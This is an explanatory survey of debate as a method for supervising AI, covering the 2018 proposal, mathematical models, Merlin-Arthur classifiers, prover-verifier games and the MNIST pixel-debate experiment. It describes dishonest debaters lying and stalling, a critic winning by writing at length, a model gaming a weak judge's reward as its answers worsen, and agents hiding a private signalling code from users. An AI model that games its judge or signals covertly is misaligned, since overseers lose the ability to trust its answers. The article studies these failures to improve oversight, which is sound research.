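# Debate systems outside language models: results from images, knowledge graphs, fact verification and question answering

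## What a debate system is and what its results could show

In a debate system, two agents, called debaters, argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do or can compute less. The debaters and the judge can be programs or people. The judge sees only what the debaters show and then picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people responsible for them. Language models at the time were far too weak to produce arguments worth judging, so researchers who wanted to test the idea had to build debates from pixels of an image, paths through a database of facts, or sentences copied from a passage.

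*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theory paper, describes a debate's protocol as the rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. In practice, these rules determine which answer each debater claims, when each one moves, how much each may show and what counts as winning. Two systems called "debate" can differ on all of these.

### The 2018 proposal

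Much of AI training relies on people rating what a system produces. Raters don't need to be able to do the task themselves. Someone who could never do a backflip can still tell whether a simulated robot has done one. But ratings become unreliable when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. A second system could point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be wrong, and someone would have to check those too. Irving and colleagues saw debate as the natural end of this regress.

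In the debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning by playing against a copy of itself, as Go programs do.

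In the running example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or Hawaii. Each agent attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge can decide from a single line of argument instead of considering the enormous number of points that might bear on the question. Irving and colleagues supported this intuition with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

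Their whole argument depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A "lie" here is any false statement or answer that an agent defends, and the word implies nothing about a program's inner life. They hoped that if the claim holds, then at equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

They called the claim empirical and listed ways it could fail. Judges may stick to their prior beliefs. A debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies the opponent cannot refute. Training could also go in circles if both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and one then wins by going back to lying.

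### What varies from one system to the next

Debate systems differ in what counts as an argument and whether an argument can be false. In the first machine experiment, on images of handwritten digits, each move revealed one real pixel. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not invent one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) builds its mathematical model on the same restriction and explicitly sets aside the case where debaters misreport what they reveal. Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, and only the one pixel each could reveal had to be genuine. Some guaranteed access to the facts is necessary, because debating the result of a coin flip is useless if the coin is never shown.

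The central claim is about refuting lies. When no statement can be false, an experiment tests only whether one side's selection of true facts can outweigh the other's.

Debaters also don't always respond to each other. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019), agents pick sentences from a passage to support a given answer to a question about it. In one setting, each agent ignores the others' choices. In two other settings, agents consider what their competitors have already chosen before picking their next sentence. *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) describes R2D2, a system for checking facts in a database. Its two agents take turns, but each agent's moves depend only on the question and its own earlier moves, so neither can rebut the other.

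Debaters can choose which answer to defend or have one assigned. In the original proposal they choose, so nobody has to lie and both may defend the same answer. Experiments usually assign the sides. Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training would find it. They also tested precommitment, a rule that each debater must name its answer before any evidence appears and can't change it afterwards. Without that rule, a liar can wait to see which false answer the evidence favours.

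The judge in a debate system can be fixed or trained. A fixed judge does all its learning beforehand and stays unchanged while the debaters optimise against it, whereas a trained judge keeps learning from the true answers, using the evidence the debaters produce. Irving and colleagues kept theirs fixed because joint training "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", which debate is supposed to do without. Hildebrandt and colleagues trained theirs on true labels, which suits their purpose of classifying facts. However, because a fixed judge doesn't change, debaters can keep exploiting any quirk it has. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained language models to debate before a fixed judge model. The critic in their early runs learned to write at great length and won on almost every problem, until the researchers capped its word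 count.

### Knowing more in place of thinking better

The proposal concerns debaters that reason better than their judge. This was hard to arrange in 2018, because most AI systems were weaker than people. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead, by showing them something the judge could not see and limiting how much of it they could pass on. The difference between what the debaters and the judge can see is the information gap. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a companion article for general readers, the full image stands for information beyond human scale, and each revealed pixel stands for a point made in conversation.

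Withholding information from the judge is convenient for experiments because the researcher knows the right answer and can set exactly how much the judge sees, such as four pixels or a few hundred characters of quotation. But a judge who lacks information can improve just by receiving some, which isn't enough for a judge who lacks ability. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, where being able to inspect every line doesn't help.

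Later researchers conceded the point. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid a story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. They noted that a future model could outmatch its supervisors in ways other than having access to more text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) argued that the gap between debaters and judge in experiments should come from differences in several capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda, likewise calls for experiments that accurately simulate the future gap between people and superhuman AI.

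Debate has done less well in experiments without hidden information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer, on programming tasks and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also gave the debaters no source that the judge lacked. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it mostly brought no comparable gain for weaker language models acting as judges and sometimes made their verdicts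 worse. Success across an information gap is therefore good evidence that competing agents can find and pass on relevant facts, but it takes a further argument to extend that result to a gap in ability.

### Three scores for the same debates

Researchers report the outcome of debates in at least three ways. The honest win rate is the share of debates won by the debater with the true answer. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's own final answer is correct. Selection accuracy is how often an agent that is free to choose picks the correct answer to defend. Two of these measures are equivalent in some protocols, but in general they can differ widely.

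This example uses ten invented debates about handwritten digits. In each, debater A picks a digit to defend. Debater B must defend the true digit unless A has picked it, in which case B must defend a false one, so exactly one debater always defends the true digit. The judge scores every digit from 0 to 9. The debater whose digit scores higher wins, and the judge's own answer is the digit that scores highest overall.

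| Debates | Digit A defends | Digit that wins the debate | Judge's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | true | true | true |
| 6–7 | true | true | a false digit nobody defended |
| 8–9 | true | false | false |
| 10 | false | false | false |

The honest win rate is 70%, because the true digit beats its rival in debates 1 to 7. Judge accuracy is lower, at 50%, because a third digit outscores both claimed digits in debates 6 and 7. Selection accuracy is 90%.

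The first two scores are the same when there are only two possible answers and the judge must choose one. They can differ when there are ten, so the original digit experiment should be interpreted with care, because it compared an honest win rate with the judge's unaided accuracy over all ten digits. Khan and colleagues use a plain win rate, which is how often the judge picks a given debater's answer, whether or not it is true. This measures persuasiveness and can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

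Which score matters depends on how the agent is used after training. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a trained agent can state its answer without debating. Users then get the answer the agent selected, so selection accuracy is the relevant score. An experiment that assigns every side in advance cannot measure selection accuracy.

### What a debate result has to beat

A score means little without a comparison, and each of the usual comparisons rules out a different explanation. The weakest comparison is with the judge alone. If debate beats it, the judge gained something from the exchange, though perhaps only facts. Where the judge would otherwise see nothing, a better control is an equal amount of evidence picked at random. If debate beats that, deliberate selection helped, even though an opponent made half the choices. This still doesn't show that the opponent was useful, since a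 single agent selecting all the evidence might have done better.

Consultancy, in which a single agent tries to convince the judge without an opponent, addresses that doubt. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline and gave the consultant double the length limit, so that the judge could receive as much text and quotation per round as in a debate. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This keeps the starting odds the same as in a debate and imitates a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the rater cannot tell true answers from ones that only sound true.

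It also makes consultancy rather easy to beat. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right exactly half the time, however good the consultants were. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledged this about their own comparison, which favoured debate, and added open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer. Their judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, judges were slightly less accurate if the choice was correct and much more accurate if it was wrong.

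The highest baseline is a judge with full information. Matching this judge would mean the debate had conveyed everything that mattered. Surpassing it would be more interesting, because access to facts could not explain the gain. Khan and colleagues tested language-model judges on two-answer questions about a hidden story. The judges scored 48% alone, which is about chance, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate, while a judge model that could read the story scored 92.5%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that debate always beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned a side, but never matched the judge who had read the source. On tasks with nothing hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the weaker judge working alone.

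### Three aims under one name

Some researchers use debate to get more accurate answers. Several copies of a language model discuss a problem and then vote, often without a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues rightly distinguish this from debate before a judge, because it succeeds if the answers improve for the amount of computation used, which can happen without any supervision.

Other debate systems are built to explain decisions. Hildebrandt and colleagues designed R2D2 so that users could trace a classification back to the evidence on each side and overrule it if they disagreed. Training the judge on known answers is not a problem for this purpose. Treating such a system as a test of oversight is a problem, because a debate can explain a decision well without leading the judge to the right answer. For example, a debate might show clearly why a classifier mistook a wolf for a dog, but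 if its judge then endorses "dog", the debate has failed as supervision.

Oversight means getting correct answers or good behaviour from a system that knows or can do more than its supervisor, and it is by far the most demanding of these aims. The judge has to be weaker than the debaters, the true answers have to be unavailable during training, and the method has to keep working as the debaters get better at winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues came close to those conditions with mathematics problems, using the correct answers only to measure the results. A model trained to please the weaker judge with no opponent soon earned higher rewards even as its answers got worse. With a critic arguing against it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer as training continued. The two-point difference in the peak is small. The longer-lasting accuracy matters more,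 because a supervisor who lacks the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

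## Mathematical models of debate over revealed evidence

The hope that a weak judge could supervise much stronger debaters comes from complexity theory, and it depends on debaters making claims that an opponent can attack. In most early experiments, debaters could reveal facts but make no claims beyond their opening answer. But mathematical models show that this restricted game fails on some questions, however well the debaters play.

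### What a second adviser adds

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If one adviser with unlimited computing power can give it a proof, it can also answer the questions in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs short enough to check in polynomial time. For example, a sudoku solution may be hard to find but is easy to check.

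The judge can answer harder questions when a second adviser attacks the first. With one statement each, the answer is "yes" if Alice has a statement that wins against every reply Bob could make. Each further round adds another choice for Alice and another set of possible replies from Bob. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate before the same judge answers every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

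For example, Alice might state how many of the 2^100 numbers of up to 100 bits are prime. The judge can quickly test whether one number is prime but cannot test them all, so Alice also states how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on down to a single number, which the judge can test.

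Suppose Alice claims that seven of the numbers below 16 are prime, when only six are (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She says four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. The count of four is right, so Bob challenges the three. Alice splits them into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. She then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges 14–15, and Alice has to say which of those numbers is prime. She picks 15, the judge tests it, and she loses. A range of 2^100 numbers takes only 100 such steps, and the judge only has to add pairs of counts and test one number at the end.

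Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the true count at the start. This conclusion assumes optimal play, which requires Bob to be able to count the primes himself so that he knows which count is false. It also assumes a judge limited only by time, who never misunderstands a statement or clings to a prior belief. Irving and colleagues warned that their complexity arguments were "analogies only". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) says that assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power is too strong. A variant called doubly-efficient debate relaxes that assumption but solves a more limited class of problems.

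The judge in this argument lacks time but may look at any part of the question. In most experiments, the judge lacks information instead.

### When debaters can only reveal facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, analyses feature debate, a game much closer to those experiments. A world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel. A question is a function that turns the list into a number between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, the result is 1 or 0.

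Both debaters see the whole list and state their answers at the same time. They then take turns revealing N features each, with a randomly chosen debater going first. The judge knows the probability of each possible world and updates correctly on each revealed feature. Its final belief is the average answer across the worlds that remain possible. The debater whose answer is closer to that belief wins, and the error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

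Kovařík and Carey rule out lies about features on the grounds that an opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it. They also assume, more questionably, that the judge treats the features as if they had been picked at random, ignoring that two interested parties picked them.

This game produces the correct answer whenever that answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. When the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as high as 1, the maximum, in the worst world and one half on average.

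Suppose the question is whether a machine has passed all 100 of its safety checks. If it failed one, the debater arguing "no" reveals that check and the matter is settled in a single move. If it passed them all, the debater arguing "yes" has to reveal all 100, while the opponent spends its moves on irrelevant features. Say that each check is as likely to pass as to fail, independently of the others. After 50 revealed passes, the judge still puts the chance that the other 50 also passed at about one in a quadrillion. After 99, it is one half. (To reach the maximum error of 1, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and count a condition as met only at exactly 1. The judge's belief then stays at zero until the last condition appears.)

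This happens partly because the judge is naive. If a check had failed, the debater arguing "no" would have revealed it and won. A judge who thought about this could infer from that debater's silence that the machine had passed. Irving and colleagues relied on this kind of inference in their informal cat-or-dog game. If Alice claims that a pixel is green and Bob does not use his one pixel to prove otherwise, he has in effect conceded the point.

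Silence does not help the judge when the question is parity, meaning whether the number of ones among 100 random bits is odd. While even one bit is hidden, odd and even are equally likely, so a judge who has seen 99 true and relevant facts is still at one half. Two debaters with 50 reveals each could show all 100 bits between them, but either can prevent this by revealing something irrelevant. Unless one debater can reveal all 100 bits alone, the best answer for both debaters is "one half", which is off by one half whatever the bits are.

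A judge can need far less evidence when debaters can make claims about it as well as reveal it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In their method, one debater, Alice, writes out a whole computation, and the other, Bob, points to a single faulty step. For the parity of 100 bits, which a judge could not determine from 99 revealed bits, Alice would write down the running parity after each bit. If her final value is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob gives its position. The judge then reads ten bits in all: seven for the position, and one each for the running parity before the step, the new bit, and the running parity after it.

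Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the judge must read about 20. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether debates between language models would behave this way.

### Stalling, swings and strong evidence

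Kovařík and Carey also describe questions on which a dishonest debater benefits from stalling. Suppose the answer is "yes" unless a rare problem has occurred, and the problem has an equally rare fix. The two cancel out in the judge's initial belief. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in "yes" drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a move to reveal the fix. With enough such problems, the honest debater never gets to the main case. Stalling is even more effective when each objection takes several moves to explain away.

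A judge of parity can also be confident yet easily swayed. If nearly all bits are zero, the judge always expects no more ones, so each revealed one flips its belief between "almost certainly even" and "almost certainly odd", and the last debater to speak wins.

This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is to run the debate again with the order of speakers reversed. Suppose optimal play leaves the judge at 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other. The true answer cannot be close to both, so optimal play must lead to an answer that is wrong by 0.2 or more in at least one order. But finding no gap does not show that the debate works. For the parity of fair random bits, the judge ends at one half in either order, and the debate is still useless.

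Debate does better when each feature is a separate piece of evidence that shifts the odds by a fixed factor, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence, the order of speaking makes no difference, and there is one best answer for both. The remaining error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to reveal.

That error can still reverse the verdict. For example, if one side has three facts that each multiply its odds by ten, and the other has twenty facts that each double its odds, all the evidence together favours the side with twenty facts by about 1,000 to 1. But if each debater may reveal only three facts, the judge favours the side with three facts by 125 to 1, even when both debaters play perfectly and neither lies.

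### Judging how easily each side finds evidence

A judge can also learn something from how much evidence each side had to choose from. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage usually went with higher or lower productivity. The politician knows that 32 of the 40 increases support one side and 8 support the other, but not which side has the 32. An economist for each side submits four examples. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from the examples themselves.

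The politician can get around this by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify. More generally, the politician could put every possible set of four examples in a random order and let the highest-ranked submission win. Thirty-two examples make 35,960 sets of four and eight make 70, so the wrong economist would win about 0.2% of the time. Neither economist needs to know what evidence the other has. Heckett and Conitzer show that if they do know, another kind of rule can make the error shrink even faster as the imbalance grows.

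This is a clever result, but the politician's question is a convenient test case because its correct answer is defined as the one with more examples. On other questions, a false answer may have many facts in its favour. Finding a good rule can also be hard, and even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete.

### A helper, a deceiver and a judge who may abstain

A judge who learns from the choice of evidence is a problem for anyone using debate to explain decisions. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that picks part of an image and a classifier that names the image's class from that part alone. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every image contains both sea and sky. The two programs can learn a private code in which sea means boat and sky means island. Accuracy is then perfect,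 but a user shown the patch of sea learns nothing about why the image shows a boat.

Their remedy is to add an adversary, Morgana. Merlin picks features that should lead the classifier, Arthur, to the correct class, while Morgana picks features from the same image that should lead him to a wrong one. Arthur sees one selection at a time without knowing who made it, and may answer "Don't know". If Arthur and Merlin use the code, Morgana can send the sky from a picture of a boat and get the answer "island". Arthur's best response is to answer "Don't know" when shown sea or sky, which forces Merlin to show features that distinguish the classes.

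Two measurements indicate whether this has worked. Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's features, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong one. From these, Wäldchen and colleagues derive a lower bound on precision, the probability that another image containing the selected feature belongs to the same class. Write *c* for the completeness error and *s* for the soundness error, each taken from the class where it is larger. If both classes are equally common and Morgana is as good at finding features as Merlin, then

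precision ≥ 1 − *c* − κ*s* / (1 − *c* + κ*s*).

The extra quantity κ measures how strongly features that are spread over many images in one class are concentrated in a few images in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with a set of 14 pictures for which κ is 6. One class contains six pictures that each show a different fish and one picture of six fruits. The other contains six pictures that each show a different fruit and one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the two that show six objects. Yet each individual fish appears once in each class, so its precision is one half.

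With both errors at 5%, the bound guarantees 90% precision if κ is 1, but only 71% if κ is 6. Nobody can yet calculate κ for a realistic dataset, so the guarantee depends on assuming that κ is small. It also assumes that Morgana is roughly as capable as Merlin.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the pairs 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. Merlin and Morgana each revealed a limited number of pixels. Small selections of pixels recur in many of these simple images, so the researchers could measure precision directly. Merlin's pixels for one picture of a 4 matched 13 images in the collection, all 4s, and his pixels for a 2 matched 16 images, all 2s. The measured precision was always above the bound, and close to it when Merlin could reveal many pixels. The bound became very weak for small selections, partly because Arthur tended to give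 up on one of the two digits.

They also trained the system on five digits, with and without Morgana, ten times each. Without Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low even when the revealed pixels said little about the digit, so Merlin was signalling the answer through his choice of pixels. With Morgana present and a soundness error below 5%, this signalling stopped, so Arthur made more mistakes when Merlin could reveal only a few pixels.

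Census records make the cheating easier to see. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur to accept only men, judging from one attribute per person, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. When they ignored soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could infer sex from which attribute he was shown. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty stopped that, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship, which both correlate strongly with sex. When they put these back, Merlin mostly used relationship and accuracy rose to 71%. Relationship meets the guarantee that a feature carries information about the class, because it is a proxy for sex.

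### Hearing both sides together

Unlike a debate judge, Arthur never compares Merlin's evidence with Morgana's. Wäldchen and colleagues built a counterexample to show that their guarantee fails if he does. In a simplified version, each item is a pair of consecutive whole numbers. The pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 belong to class A, and 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 belong to class B. Each player reveals one number from the pair or nothing. Every number except 1 and 9 appears in one pair from each class, so on its own it gives no information about the class. For example, 4 appears in both 3–4 and 4–5.

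Suppose Merlin always reveals the smaller number. If Arthur sees two different numbers, he knows the pair. If he sees only one, he assumes it is the smaller. When the pair is 3–4, Merlin reveals 3. Morgana can reveal 4, which completes the pair, reveal 3, which adds nothing, or stay silent, and Arthur correctly answers A in each case. If he had to judge each player's evidence separately, Morgana could reveal 4 alone, and Arthur would take the pair to be 4–5 and answer B. No rule for judging the evidence separately avoids every such error. The best balance Arthur and Merlin can achieve in this example still fails on one pair in four in each class, so the completeness and soundness errors are each one quarter.

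Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the debate is for. The judge is right every time and the adversary cannot prevent this, so the debate succeeds as oversight. But it fails as an explanation, because a user shown the number 3 has no reason to believe the class is A without knowing the convention. A judge's accuracy in a debate therefore does not prove that the evidence shown would convince anyone else.

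### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a single prover that always argues for "yes", whether or not it is true, and a verifier that is rewarded in training for being right. The outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first and on when the verifier sees the case. If the verifier commits to a checking rule before it sees the case and before the prover chooses a strategy, every equilibrium is a reliable proof system. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because informative ones would help the verifier reject false cases. If the verifier sees the case before choosing its rule, the rule can be the right answer itself, so the verifier never learns to check anything. If both choose at once, a reliable proof system is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome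 in which the verifier ignores the prover.

Anil and colleagues tried this on two small tasks. In one, the prover sees a bit and sends one of 16 symbols, of which one is available only when the bit is 1 and another only when it is 0. In the other, the verifier has to find out whether a 10-by-10 image contains a plus sign of a particular colour, but can look at only part of the image, and the prover tells it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover, or the messages themselves, to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true case. Its score for resisting false ones was 1.0 throughout, except for 0.99 against optimised messages in the image task. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover scored 0.0. (The paper calls this score both precision and specificity. Only specificity, the share of false cases rejected, can be zero for a verifier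 that accepts every true case.)

### Predictions that experiments can test

The simplest experiment is to vary how many facts each debater may reveal. On parity questions, accuracy should stay flat until one debater alone can reveal all the facts, and then jump. There should be no such threshold when the facts are independent pros and cons. An experimenter could also compare claims that one fact can refute with claims that take many facts to prove. The honest debater should win more often when refuting a claim, even with the same judge and the same limit on facts.

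A more important experiment would keep the hidden information and the number of verified facts the same, and change only whether debaters may make claims about the unverified facts. Parity is a good test because the predicted difference is so large. If allowing claims did not improve the results, either the debaters failed to find each other's errors or the judge failed to follow the challenges, and the complexity argument would have little practical use for those debaters and that judge.

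Researchers can easily reverse the order of speaking in almost any debate system, and they don't need true labels to do so. They can just as easily freeze the judge and give the debaters more computing power, though they need the correct answers to measure any loss of accuracy. The theory gives a particular reason to run this second test on a judge trained on randomly chosen evidence, like the one in the 2018 digit game. Such a judge's decision rule is fixed before the debaters choose their strategies, as Anil and colleagues recommend, but its training included no evidence chosen by an adversary.

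## Digit classification with a fixed judge

Irving and colleagues ran the first machine test of debate in 2018 on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, shown light on a black background. They trained a judge to recognise digits from a few pixels picked at random. The judge then had to identify digits from pixels picked by two opponents, one of which was trying to make it choose the wrong digit.

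### How the game works

The judge was a small convolutional network, a standard kind of neural network for images, which the researchers took almost unchanged from a programming tutorial. Its input was the position and brightness of each revealed pixel. They trained one judge on about 3.8 million examples with six random non-black pixels each, and another on about 6.4 million examples with four. On new random sets, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

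The researchers then froze the judge. Training one side in advance had a precedent. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) reported that when a teacher network and a student network learn together, the teacher's examples work well for the student but usually make no sense to people. Training the two in turn produced examples that people could interpret.

In the main version of the game, one debater claims the true digit and the other, the liar, claims a false one. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel each until the judge has seen four or six. The judge network scores all ten digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins, regardless of the other eight scores.

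In one game that Irving and colleagues describe, the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 5 and a 6 share. The honest debater then reveals pixels in the top right corner, which is blank in most 6s, and the judge chooses 5.

The debaters were search programs that did not learn between games. Before each move, a program used Monte Carlo tree search to run 10,000 rollouts, each of which followed one line of play to the end and got the judge's verdict on the resulting pixels. The search spent more rollouts on promising moves while still trying neglected ones, and the program then played the move it had explored most. The programs could consult the judge freely on the test images. Irving and colleagues wanted to approximate perfect debaters, so the experiment shows what good play leads to but not whether training would produce it.

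Even 10,000 rollouts fall far short of a complete search. A typical MNIST digit has about 150 non-black pixels, so a six-pixel debate can play out in about ten trillion ways.

To find the best lie for each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and credited the liar with a win if any of the nine succeeded. This makes the test demanding, but it also lets the liar win by luck. If the honest debater should beat all nine lies but blunders in 1% of games because its search is imperfect, the liar would be credited with a win on almost 9% of images. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged three games with different random seeds for each lie.

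### What the honest debater won

The results below include that averaging. "Liar free" means that the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge gave any wrong answer. "Liar committed" means that the liar had to name its digit before the first pixel.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | First to move | Honest win rate, liar free | Honest win rate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
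| 4 | 48.2% | honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without the averaging over seeds, the honest debater beat a committed liar on 83.8% of images with four pixels and 87.7% with six. The table also gives 83.8% as the rate for an honest debater moving first, but that is a different measurement. Averaging changes these rates by little more than a percentage point, so the result doesn't depend on it.

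Precommitment matters much more, raising the honest win rate by 25.5 points with four pixels and by 14.5 with six. Suppose the image is a 4, and the honest debater has one pixel left to play. One available pixel would rule out a 9 and another would rule out a 7, but none rules out both. If the liar has committed to either digit, the honest debater wins by playing the pixel that rules it out. A liar that has not committed can wait to see which pixel appears, then steer the judge towards the other digit.

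Under the nine-lies rule, the liar needs some false digit to outscore the true one at the end of either version. The versions differ only in whether that digit must be the same whatever the honest debater does. Irving and colleagues think short debates can work because of this commitment, since a debater that has declared its case leaves its opponent far fewer arguments to answer. They consider the committed version closer to the debate they proposed, and included the other mainly for illustration.

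### Comparing a win rate with an accuracy

In the six-pixel experiment, the judge was 59.4% accurate over all ten digits, and debate had an 88.9% win rate against one named rival digit, the most successful of the nine for each image. Irving and colleagues summarised this as debate turning a 59.4% accurate judge into an 88.9% accurate debate, although the two figures measure different things.

The results with a free liar allow a fairer comparison. There, the honest debater wins only if the judge scores the true digit above all nine others, so its win rate is also the judge's accuracy on the revealed pixels. Debate raised that accuracy from 48.2% on random pixels to 59.7% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 74.4% with six. These gains of 11.5 and 15 points are rather impressive given that an adversary chose half the pixels, but they are much smaller than the 37 and 29.5 points suggested by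 the headline figures. When the honest debater had to move first with four pixels, the judge did only 2.8 points better than on random pixels.

The results from the committed game need a different control, in which the experimenter names the same lie in advance, shows the judge random pixels and counts how often the true digit outscores that lie. This rate would be at least as high as the judge's ordinary accuracy, because a digit that outscores all nine others also outscores any one of them. The reported gains are therefore upper limits on how much the debaters' choice of pixels improved the judge's performance in that game.

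The chance baseline for the 88.9% figure is 10%, which is how often a judge that ranked the digits at random would put the true one first. This is lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss between two answers because the liar gets nine attempts on each image and needs only one to succeed.

Irving and colleagues suggest that honesty has an advantage because an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. The gains against a free liar support this for MNIST, but mathematical models of debate over revealed facts show that it need not hold for other kinds of question.

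### Which lies succeed

When the judge sees random pixels, its mistakes are spread fairly widely over the digits. In debate, most of the lies that succeed are claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9, and it is particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

The likely reason is that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, so nearly every light pixel in a 5 is also consistent with an 8. But a 5 has a gap where an 8 would have a stroke. An honest debater could refute the false claim that the digit is an 8 by revealing one black pixel in that gap, but the rules forbid it.

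Irving and colleagues offered this as a probable explanation but did not test it. Testing it would require letting debaters reveal black pixels and training a new judge on sets that include them, because the existing judge was trained without them. If the successful lies then spread over other digits, the restriction caused the clustering, but if they still clustered on 8 and 9, the judge would be the more likely cause.

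Either way, the errors are systematic. Someone who used these debates to label images would mislabel many 4s as 9s, and repeating the debates would reproduce the same mistakes. The remaining 11.1% of liar wins is therefore more worrying than an equal rate of random error.

### Stronger search, more pixels and other images

In 2019 Vojtěch Kovařík and four collaborators rebuilt the experiment at the AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams do research projects. They used a slightly different version of the tree search and got results similar to the original. They also varied the number of pixels and the strength of the debaters, and repeated the game on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing in ten categories.

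The honest debater won more often as the number of revealed pixels rose from four to six to ten. It won somewhat less often on clothing than on digits. The team attributed this mainly to the clothing images having more non-black pixels, which give a search program many more moves to consider.

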